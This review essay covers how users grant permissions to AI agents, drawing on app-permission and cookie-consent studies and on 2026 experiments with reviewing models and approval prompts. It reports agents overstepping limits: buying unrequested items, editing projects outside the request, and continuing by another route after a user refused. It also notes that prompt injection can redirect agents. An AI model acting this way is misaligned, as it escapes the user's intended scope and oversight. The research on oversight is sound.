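Six of the 21 systems let users write permissions as sentences. In four, a model converts the sentences into a more structured form. AirGapAgent uses a model to judge compliance, and GuardAgent keeps the sentences as they are but generates new checking code for every request. None of the six relies only on the acting model to follow the permissions.

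Michael and Roesner identify three aims among the proposals. Twelve systems try to reduce the effort of specifying permissions, eleven give the permissions a formal basis, and twelve enforce them deterministically, which here means without relying on a model to detect violations. They conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims. This doesn't quite match their lists, because FORGE appears in all three. They don't explain the discrepancy, and they name AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the closest. Each of the remaining 20 systems lacks at least one of the aims, so the combination is rare even if FORGE counts.

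A system that achieves all three aims could still enforce the wrong permission, because none of them requires the rule to match what the user meant.

### The argument for keeping authority outside natural language

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, argue that systems must represent authority outside natural language. Their argument can be set out in four premises, some of which they leave implicit:

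1. Ordinary requests leave out limits on which decisions about access depend. "Handle my travel" gives no spending ceiling or list of acceptable airports, and doesn't settle whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the user's identity documents.
2. A system needs to settle these limits before the agent acts.
3. A model's interpretation of the request is not a safe way to settle them.
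4. Machine-enforceable permissions can express them, as named resources, permitted operations, caps on value and time, conditions for renewal, and requirements for approval.

Zhu and Cai conclude that a separate layer should translate the user's intent into permissions of this kind. People would still say what they want in ordinary language, but software would compile it into a policy that someone can review.

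Ordinary English can state precise limits, as in "Book one refundable hotel room for at most €150 a night." "Handle my travel" leaves out important limits mainly because it is so short. Formal rules also have gaps. The Cedar rule for the Lisbon hotel capped the price and the number of nights but not the number of bookings, so an assistant could have paid for ten rooms. Structured formats are better at making some omissions obvious. A sentence without a spending limit looks complete, but under RFC 9396 a payment request fails if it lacks a required amount.

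Something has to allow or stop the payment by the time the assistant tries to make it, but a person can decide at that moment, so the system doesn't have to settle every limit beforehand. Hart warned that people who fix a rule's meaning too rigidly in advance decide future cases "in the dark", and may have to include cases they would rather have left out. Zhu and Cai accept a version of this, writing that goals such as treating a person fairly can't generally be reduced to a single test, and that accountable human judgment has to deal with what the tests don't cover. Still, a user who can't define "reasonable" can often say what would be outrageous. A cap of €300 a night rules out the worst readings of the word, though it doesn't identify a reasonable room.

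Most of the disagreement is about whether a model's interpretation is safe enough. One argument for relying on it is that people have always delegated in words. A manager can ask an assistant to book something reasonable without writing a policy file, and this usually works. It works partly because a human assistant often knows the manager's habits and has a job to lose, and because many employers also limit spending on the company card. Agents are also much more vulnerable than people to web pages and emails containing text written to redirect the model that reads them. Zhu and Cai point out that once the model has credentials, such text can lead to leaked data or unauthorised changes. A spending limit on the card still applies regardless of what the model has read.

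A reviewing model reduces the danger but does not remove it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that it may let risky actions through if the user's intent is ambiguous. How often models misread permissions has to be measured, and the rate may change as models improve. For now, the premise looks strong for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and fairly weak for easily reversed ones, such as moving a newsletter to the trash.

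Machine-enforceable permissions may also express people's intentions poorly. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". A program can check that rule with complete reliability, but a Python command can run almost any code, including code that deletes the user's files, and few of these users probably meant to permit that. Anthropic suspends permission rules that are known to allow arbitrary code when a user turns on auto mode. A sentence can be safer than a formal rule in this respect, because a model that reads "you can run my Python tests" might notice that a script isn't a test, which a program that checks only the first word of a command cannot do.

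Zhu and Cai acknowledge that a technically valid call can go against a preference the user never stated, and that several permitted calls can add up to a result that is not permitted. Their argument is therefore convincing about outer limits, such as how much money an agent can spend or which files it can reach, but much less convincing as a reason to remove natural language from every decision about authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* similarly treats natural language as useful guidance about tasks but too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

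OpenAI combines fixed limits with a reviewing model in its own use of Codex. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, fixed settings determine which folders the agent can write to, and a network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The reviewing model handles requests outside the fixed limits, which a person would otherwise have to review.

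## What app permissions and cookie banners show about understanding

Fixed limits and reviewing policies both depend on a person having agreed to them. Much of the research on how people agree to wording that someone else wrote comes from older software: phone apps that request access to the camera or contacts, and websites that request permission to store *cookies*, small files that let a site or an advertiser recognise a returning browser. People are usually busy with something else when these requests appear, and the company asking usually wants them to agree.

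### Three tests of an informed grant

A grant is informed if the person noticed the request before answering it, understood what it covers, and could act on that understanding.

Understanding is fairly easy to define for a setting that a program enforces. The grantor also has a construed scope, which is correct when it equals the enforced scope. A person who thinks that "read text messages" includes sending them has construed the scope too broadly. A person is able to act if they know of a working way to refuse or narrow the request, whether or not they use it. Someone who understands a request and accepts it has made an informed grant, so a high acceptance rate isn't by itself a sign of failure.

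Each test matters only for people who passed the one before, so the share of informed grants is a product:

P(informed) = P(noticed) × P(understood | noticed) × P(could act | noticed and understood)

If 60% of people pass at each of the three steps, only about 22% of grants are informed. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, uses a longer chain of this kind. Its model of how people process warnings also includes whether they believe the warning and whether they care about the risk.

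European data-protection law requires consent to be informed. But *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used* (2023), a paper on how people perceive the purposes listed in consent notices, reports that many studies have found that consent is often assumed to be informed.

### Noticing the request

When Felt and colleagues studied Android, it listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In September 2011 the researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through ads in apps. In October they watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones in a coffee shop, without mentioning security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. The observations gave almost the same figure, even though people tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys. Of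 the 24 people whose attention the researchers could judge, 4 looked at the list, 10 didn't look but knew it was there, and 10 didn't know it existed.

Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. One participant had once worried about apps that asked for her location, but so many asked that she gradually stopped worrying. This is *habituation*, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings at the time, some for fairly harmless abilities such as connecting to a Bluetooth device. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding warnings that had no clear risk behind them, because these teach people to ignore the rest.

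A phone could instead ask only about sensitive data, each time an app tries to access it. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how often that would be. They lent 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded every use of a permission during a week of normal use. Apps obtained the user's location, text messages or browser history, or sent a text, 5,111 times per person per day. At five seconds per answer, prompts for all of these would take about seven hours a day. Of the 27 million requests for protected resources, 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Android showed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps usually worked out the location in other ways, and the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

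Cookie banners raise the same problem across websites. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019. The researchers didn't ask visitors for consent to the study beforehand, because they wanted natural behaviour and expected most visitors to ignore a notice about it. In the first experiment, 14,135 visitors saw the same cookie notice, with an "Accept" and a "Decline" button, in one of six positions. When the notice was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, compared with 9.6% when it was a thin bar along the bottom of the screen and 2.9% when the bar was along the top. Most of the 1,000 real notices the researchers examined were at the bottom or the top.

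The corner notice probably did better because it covered the text people were trying to read, so a click doesn't show that anyone read the notice. Of 61 people who clicked and then answered a short questionnaire, 44 said they clicked because the notice annoyed them, and 13 said it was habit. Of 49 who hadn't clicked, 20 hadn't seen it. Only 0.37% of visitors who had the chance answered the questionnaire, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most, so visitors as a whole may well have paid less attention.

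### Understanding what it covers

In the survey by Felt and colleagues, each person also saw three of eleven Android warnings and chose what each one allowed from four options, "none of these" and "I don't know". Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, 8 got them all right.

| Warning | Heading above it | Entirely correct | A power it didn't give, and how many chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
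| Read calendar events | Your personal information | 45.5% | Adding events, 11.4% |
| Read SMS or MMS | Your messages | 31.2% | Reading email, 38.5% |
| Directly call phone numbers | Services that cost you money | 19.3% | Charging a credit card, 31.8% |
| Read phone state and identity | Phone calls | 4.7% | Seeing who the user had called, 43.0% |

The low scores overstate the confusion a little, because an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. Of the 906 answers, 21% were fully correct. Another 17% included only some of the right options, so the person had understood the permission too narrowly, and 15% mixed right and wrong options. Even the researchers made a mistake on the camera question, discovering after they wrote it that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission, which made all four options correct.

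Many of the errors seem to come from Android's headings, which were broader than the warnings and printed in much larger type. In the coffee shop, participants explained the permissions of an app they already used, which the researchers had expected to be easier. On average they described 39% of the permissions correctly and 29% too broadly. Nearly all of the overbroad descriptions came from the heading. One man saw "read contact data" under "Your personal information" and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

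People had even more trouble telling what a permission didn't allow. The researchers asked each participant whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, and only 9 of 25 answered correctly, about what guessing would produce. Eleven people wrongly thought the app could. One of them had done some Android programming, and reasoned that two other permissions probably included texting. He couldn't rule this out without knowing that Android had a separate permission for sending texts, which wasn't on the list he saw because the app hadn't requested it. To know what a permission excludes, a person has to know about related permissions, and Android had 134 permissions in all. Similarly, a user who reads Google's description of `gmail.modify` has to know about other Gmail permissions to tell what it leaves out.

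Seeing an app on screen helps people only a little in telling which permissions it is using. Wijesekera and colleagues showed participants screenshots from their own phone use that week and asked which of five permissions an app had been using at that moment. Participants picked the right one 44% of the time when the app was visible and 29% when it was running in the background. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

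Cookie notices are supposed to state what the cookies are for. Of the 1,000 notices that Utz and colleagues examined, 38.6% named a specific purpose (such as measuring the audience), 45.5% gave a generic one (such as improving the user's experience), and most of the rest gave none. A generic purpose excludes almost nothing, so a visitor can understand every word without learning what the site will do. Even the plain category of "necessary" cookies puzzled some people. One visitor objected that nobody needs cookies to view a website, and another suspected that the site could hide something under the label.

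Utz and colleagues found that changing the wording of cookie notices had only small effects. In their third experiment, with 32,225 visitors, some notices said that the site "uses cookies" and others that it "collects your data". Slightly more people made a choice when the notice mentioned cookies, with an effect size of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size was 0.31 for the notice's position and 0.50 for design that steered people towards accepting. A link to the privacy policy made no significant difference to how many people responded.

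### Explanations from the developer

Apple's iOS, and later Android, also let developers include their own reason for a request in the prompt, such as "Your location is used to find drivers nearby". If people read these reasons, a good one should persuade more of them than one that explains nothing.

In 2014, Tan and colleagues tested requests for six kinds of data on 772 smartphone users. According to *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026), people granted more requests when the app gave a reason, and the content of the reason apparently made no difference.

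Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, built on that study with 2,579 Android users in the United States. Each participant imagined installing a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app that asked for their location. The prompt gave no reason, an informative reason, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality"), or one that mentioned advertising. This time the reasons had no measurable effect. For the wallpaper app, 40.9% of people refused when given no reason and 42.1% when told that their location would help to optimise the app's advertising.

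Most people probably hadn't taken in the sentence. At the end, only 32% could identify the reason they had just seen for the ride-sharing app from a list of six answers that included "I don't know". But the reason still had no effect when Berke and Johnson repeated the analysis with only the 829 people who identified it correctly, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. People may already know why a ride-sharing app requests their location, in which case a sentence explaining it tells them nothing new.

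The participants did choose sensibly in one respect. Android lets people share either their precise location or only the general area. Of those who agreed to share anything, 90.7% chose "precise" for the ride-sharing app, and 71.3% chose "approximate" for local news. These results are much better than those from 2011, but the request was also easier to understand, because it showed two options side by side and people could judge them against a familiar app. Still, 57% let the wallpaper app have their location, which it didn't need, and 19% gave it their precise location. People seem to have relied on what they knew about each kind of app, yet many still agreed to a request that made no sense. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody risked anything by being careless.

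Other recent work is more favourable to explanations. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, describes a study in which Elbitar and colleagues analysed more than 9,500 popular Android apps and tested different ways of phrasing the reason for a permission request. People felt better informed and more in control when the reason was specific, such as attaching photos to posts, than when it was "The app needs storage access", and both feelings raised approval. These results don't necessarily conflict with Berke and Johnson's, because people can feel informed without knowing what an app can do. For example, an app that requests storage access to attach one photo may get access to every photo. Developers who want more approvals have a reason to write specific explanations whether or not people understand what they are allowing, so a rise in approvals can't show that people understood.

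### Expert and lay readers of the same policy

Felt and colleagues could mark their quiz because Android's software determined the right answers. Nothing comparable determines what a sentence such as "tidy up my old email" allows, or what most privacy policies allow. Privacy policies are probably the closest precedent for natural-language scopes. A company describes in prose what it may do with people's data, and its customers, regulators and courts have to work out what that description allows.

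In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues compared what privacy policies mean with what users take them to mean. They found a gap and concluded that the policies may mislead the public. People hardly read privacy policies, yet these remain the main source of information about how a company collects and shares data. They are also the basis of the American system of "notice and choice", in which a company gives notice of its practices and customers choose whether to accept them. Reidenberg and colleagues argue that this framework fails if a reasonable person can't understand a policy.

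The gap can have two causes, which call for different remedies. Lay readers may miss something that experts agree on, perhaps because a phrase has a technical meaning, in which case plainer wording would help. Or the policy may be unclear to everyone. If a company says it "may share information with partners to improve our services", even a lawyer can't tell which partners or services it means. The second problem is more serious for permissions because careful reading can't resolve it.

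The disagreement also affects software that interprets policies. People label passages from privacy policies so that models can learn to classify them, and the labellers often disagree, as Pochampally's annotators did about delegated tasks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taking disagreements into consideration* that traditional machine learning favours the consensus label and overlooks this variation. Suppose two labellers think a clause permits sharing and a third thinks it doesn't. If the developers keep only the majority label, a model trained on it learns that the clause permits sharing, but not that one of the three labellers disagreed. A model that reads permissions could become overconfident in the same way.

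### Acting on the answer

Felt and colleagues found that 56.7% of the people they surveyed said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. Only 5 of the 25 people they asked in the coffee shop could give details. Two of those five had explained permissions very badly, and one hadn't described any correctly. People can evidently refuse a request without understanding it, just as they can accept one.

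Five participants understood permissions fairly well and paid attention to them at least sometimes. Two of the five had cancelled an installation because of permissions. That is 8% of the sample, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The 8% also understates how many people were able to act on permissions, since the other three may never have come across an app that worried them.

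Cancelling meant going without the app. Felt and colleagues still opposed letting people accept or refuse each permission separately. They argued that people who can't understand the individual permissions would get a more complicated screen without more control. That is a fair warning about long lists of switches, but they seem too pessimistic about permissions such as location, which a person can reasonably refuse without knowing exactly how the phone works.

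People often relied on other people's judgment instead of their own. Of the 25 participants, 22 consulted reviews while choosing the coupon app, and 6 had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, by Benton, Camp and Garg, reports two online studies in which permission requests didn't work, even with an extra written warning, but an app's download count strongly affected whether participants installed it. Download counts are less useful than reviews because people can learn little from them about what an app does with someone's contacts, particularly if the earlier users didn't read the permissions either.

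Cookie notices are often designed to make it hard for people to act on their preferences. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the European data-protection law, describes an inspection of 300 consent notices on news sites, 297 of which used *dark patterns*, designs that trick or steer people into a choice. About 86% of the notices that Utz and colleagues sampled offered no real choice, with either just a button to confirm or no options at all.

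Their second experiment measured the effect of one such design. It involved 36,530 visitors and nine versions of the notice. Some versions listed categories of cookies with checkboxes, either all empty or all ticked in advance. The researchers then compared their results with records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices to other sites. Among people who accepted everything or declined everything, the share who accepted was:

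| | Boxes empty at first | Boxes ticked at first |
|---|---|---|
| The German site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| About 2,000 sites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The German site's software assigned visitors to versions in rotation, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about cookies. Roughly a third of each group gave one of these all-or-nothing answers. If the answers had expressed considered preferences, the two percentages would have been close. Instead, most people submitted whatever the site had filled in for them. The Cookiebot records show the same pattern across more than three million decisions, though they don't come from an experiment, and sites that tick the boxes may differ in other ways.

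Some people also believed they had no choice. Utz and colleagues asked what would happen if a visitor clicked "Decline", and 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access to the site. Another 12 thought the site would carry on as if they had accepted. Only 4 said explicitly that they could go on using it. Both mistakes are reasonable, because some sites do behave in these ways. For a grant to be informed, then, the "Decline" button has to work and the person has to expect it to work. That expectation depends partly on how other sites have treated them.

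### The setting of a data flow

People often approve of an app's access in one situation and object to the same access in another. The tests described so far don't capture this variation, because they measure only whether a person understands a permission. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains it. According to the theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but sending the same results to the patient's employer violates the norms of medicine, even though the patient gave the information willingly.

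On this view, the question "may this app know where I am?" is incomplete. Wijesekera and colleagues tried to complete it by examining particular moments. For example, one participant was playing Solitaire while Spotify, a music app, scanned for nearby wireless networks, which can reveal the phone's location. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants such moments and asked whether they would have blocked the access. Participants wanted to block 35% of 423 requests made while they were using the phone, and 30 of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one.

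People would have blocked 29% of requests from apps that were visible at the time and 43% of requests from apps in the background. Their most common objection was that the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." The researchers also built statistical models to predict these decisions for phones in use. Adding the type of permission didn't improve models that already included the person, the app and whether it was visible. General questionnaires about privacy attitudes didn't predict the decisions.

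Phone makers had meanwhile begun to move permission requests closer to the moment of use. Under the *install-time* system that Felt and colleagues studied, people answered before opening the app. *Runtime* prompts, which iOS already had and Android introduced in version 6.0, appear when the app first needs access. They do somewhat better on all three tests. They are harder to miss because they interrupt what the person is doing. The activity on the screen suggests what the access is for, and the person can refuse one permission and keep the app.

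A permission granted on first use can later cover uses the person didn't have in mind. Someone opens a map, sees a request for their location and agrees, because a map obviously needs it. The app may then keep using the permission at night, with the screen off. Wijesekera and colleagues objected to iOS's practice of asking only once because the first request is likely to come in a setting where the access makes sense, but the answer also covers settings where it doesn't. This can happen without any change in the permission's text or the person's opinion.

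Asking about each of the 5,111 daily uses would be hopeless, so the researchers tried to predict when a person would object. Their model scored 0.7 with the screen on and 0.8 with it off, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A score of 0.7 means that, given one request the person would block and one they would allow, the model ranked the unwanted request as more suspicious 70% of the time. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) turns this idea into a rule for prompting. If a person is comfortable with an app's access in some circumstances, the phone shouldn't ask again in similar ones, but it should behave differently when the circumstances change. The most useful signals were which app was in the foreground and whether the requesting app was visible.

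These studies measure whether people *expected* a flow, which isn't quite what the theory is about. People can come to expect bad practices. The woman in the coffee shop stopped worrying about her location because app after app had asked for it, and by the end she would presumably have called such requests expected. People can also make the opposite mistake and object to access that an app needs. So a system that asks only about surprising requests would probably interrupt people less over time, but partly because they had grown used to requests that once surprised them.

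### A fixed practice and an agent's later choices

When someone answers a cookie banner, the site's practice is already more or less settled. The German site used six outside services, including Google Analytics and embedded YouTube videos, and a patient visitor could have looked up what each one did. A consent screen sets what an AI assistant is able to do to a mailbox, but the user can't look up what it will do, because the model decides that after reading the messages. So understanding the permission includes predicting how a model will interpret a sentence in situations that haven't arisen yet.

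The older findings should carry over fairly directly to the consent screen itself. Like Android's list, it uses a short label for a set of operations, and people will probably read too much into broad headings and fail to notice what the label leaves out. The experiments with ticked boxes also suggest that if a product sets an action to "always allow" by default, many users will leave it there, and the setting will reflect the company's preference more than theirs.

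A permission that the user types is different because the user wrote it. They have already paid attention to "tidy up my old email", and they know roughly what they meant by it. The difficulty is getting the person or AI model that reads it to interpret it the same way. In this respect the user is more like the company that writes a privacy policy than the customer who skips it, and even companies with lawyers produce policies that readers interpret in different ways. The user also can't rely on other people's experience. An Android user could read a review by someone who had examined the same permissions, but there are no reviews of a permission typed for one mailbox and one afternoon.

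Approval prompts during a task should be easier to understand than app permissions or cookie banners. "Pay €310 for two nights at this hotel" names a concrete action when it matters, which is what critics of install-time lists wanted. But the prompts can still tire people if most concern harmless steps. Wijesekera and colleagues wanted phones to skip the prompt when a request is expected, reversible or of no concern to the user. Reversibility is a particularly useful test for agents because a program can often check it. It doesn't justify skipping prompts for disclosures, though, because nobody can take back location data a phone has shared or something an agent has read and passed on.

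An agent can also explain itself and answer questions, which a banner can't. This might improve understanding a good deal if the user asks the right question. But the experiments on developers' reasons suggest caution, because an explanation attached to a request sometimes made people more likely to approve it, regardless of what it said. Anthropic's reviewing model never sees the acting model's explanations, but a human who approves the same action usually does.

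These percentages are a poor guide to how people will respond to permission requests from AI agents. About 85% of the German site's visitors normally left within ten seconds, so they had little reason to study a notice on a page they were about to close. Someone who connects a mailbox and a payment card to an agent has more at stake and may read more carefully, at least the first time.

The phone researchers' solution to repeated prompts, asking again only when the setting changes, is also harder to apply to an assistant. A phone can use the app in the foreground as a rough sign of the setting. An assistant working on the Lisbon trip might read a conference invitation, find an old message in which the user mentions a bad knee, and ask a hotel for a room near the lift "because of the guest's knee injury", all within a minute and in the same window. The user allowed it to read email and to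 contact hotels, but neither permission mentions moving medical information from a private message into a business's records.

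## Whether people understand what they grant to AI agents

In 2026, researchers and companies began to test directly how well people understand the permissions they grant to AI agents. Most studied programmers, who already answer agents' approval prompts regularly, but the most detailed experiment involved people outside the software industry.

### A day with an assistant

Yan had 113 adults in the United States supervise the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for the goals Yan had set, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. Participants saw a plain description of each action, with the amount or recipient, but no label marking overreach.

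The experiment compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let 8 run automatically and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. In the third, participants first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of Yan's four kinds of action.

| | Approve each action | Model review | Own standing rules |
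|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than the model-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, nearly all the necessary actions went ahead and participants felt equally in control.

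In the model review design, the model chose which actions to ask participants about but never blocked any itself. Seven of its ten prompts concerned actions outside the task, yet participants approved those seven 46% of the time.

The standing rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The participants faced 245 cases of overreach in total. The "never" rules stopped 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 back to the participants, who approved 133.

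| Action outside the task | Approve each action | Model review | Own rules, where set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
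| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The last column exaggerates the difference somewhat. The most cautious people had chosen "never" for private information, so they did not see the prompt about private messages. Of all 35 people in that group, 54% let the assistant read the messages, which is still well above 35%. Perhaps people who have set a rule feel they have already been careful, but the experiment can't show why they approved more.

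The study was also limited because participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes on a testing website, and no real money or mail was at stake. Yan added 19 people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, although the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the 94 people in the original random sample. The designs differed in several ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. The study covered only one scripted day, so it can't show how people's rules and habits would change over months.

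### A mistake or a new permission

These approvals are themselves permissions. Treating them as failures assumes that the permission ended with the original request. If someone reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and clicks "Allow", the purchase arguably enters the intended scope *I* at that moment and leaves *D* ∖ *I*. Yan still counts it as overreach because the assigned task didn't call for it, but an approval under an "ask" rule doesn't break the participant's own policy.

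Some of the approvals do look like new permissions. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport, which might be useful and has no downside, while far fewer let it post publicly about their trip. People who clicked without reading would have approved both about equally often. People also revise their goals during a task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. Several changed what they wanted after seeing a partial result, for example by adding dishes to a food order once they saw the menu.

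Other approvals look more like mistakes. Before the simulated day, Yan's participants answered questions about similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 cases of overreach later went for approval to someone who had answered "never" to the matching question, and 24 were approved. People in this group spent about nine seconds on each prompt, which is enough to read one line but leaves little time to reconsider.

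The wording suggests a third explanation. The earlier question about bank records described accounts "which you didn't ask it to open", while the prompt during the day described only the action: "Read your recent bank transactions". Some participants may have understood what the assistant was about to do but lost track of whether anyone had asked for it, so they would not have knowingly extended the permission.

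Yan's experiment can't distinguish a new permission from a mistake, partly because participants hadn't written the request themselves and so had no earlier intention for the assistant to exceed. With real users, it would help to know whether they knew they were adding something when they approved it, and whether they stood by the decision after seeing the result.

### Dangerous commands among routine ones

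This difficulty largely disappears if the agent proposes something that nobody would want. Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

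Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command they reviewed. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The model stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the model had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like the habituation that researchers found with phone permissions. But habituation during the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since about five in six missed the command even near the start.

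The testers were working in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to protect. Developers guarding their own files would probably do better, but the experiment can't show by how much. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands the model blocked in the same test, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

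Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

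This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may include more work that could cause serious harm. The percentages also describe flagged sessions, which may be quite unlike ordinary ones. And whether a user had "asked for" an action was a model's interpretation.

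In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on three subscription plans. The August data came only from Claude Code, so they are little evidence of how well non-programmers would have handled the prompts that auto mode replaces.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Amazon found almost the same rate, 97.1%, in one week of command-line sessions with Kiro, its programming agent (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*). Kiro asked for approval before 15.8% of tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned approvals off from the start.

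Both companies measured their own products, and each published its figures while introducing a reviewing model to replace many of the prompts. Kiro's reviewing model also comes from Anthropic. Both companies therefore had a reason to present manual approval as a failure, although this doesn't make the figures wrong.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are inattentive, because most requests are probably fine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts concern dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer approves the other 990, a rate of 99%. Someone who rejects 30 prompts at random without reading any has a lower approval rate, 97%, but on average lets through 9.7 of the 10 dangerous commands.

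A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since by that standard Kiro's reviewing model would be careless too. In a week of use by Amazon's own staff, the model approved roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed, referred about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%, though these weren't the same requests that Kiro's users had answered. The swapped command in Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence, because the right answer was known.

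Settings files may be more informative than approval rates. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. According to Anthropic, most of these rules allow almost anything to run. At some point, 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These users may have understood the prompts and decided that answering them wasn't worth the trouble, but "don't ask again" also covers commands they haven't seen yet.

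### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described reading every request as "exhausting". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

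In such surveys, people may well overstate how careful they are. Of the survey respondents, 73.0% thought they fully understood what their agents were doing, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, said they understood only partly or not at all. They could judge the changes and logs they saw, but were less sure how the agent decided when to ask permission or what happened to their data.

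Their caution was also selective, which may be a sensible use of limited attention. About three-quarters said they checked requests more carefully if the requests involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% did so if the request was unexpected. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to allow read-only access. Read-only access helps prevent damage to files but protects less against leaks, and 61.7% of the same group said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Read-only access to a whole folder could expose such data if the folder contained a password.

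Several interviewees had seen agents stay within their permissions and still do too much. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Clicking "deny" rejects one action, but the person may have meant to rule out every way of achieving the same result.

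Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of programming agents in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many actions, such as reading a secret key, leave no trace in the finished code.

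Developers who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Without that adjustment, it might have reflected only that heavy users hear about more incidents and see more prompts.

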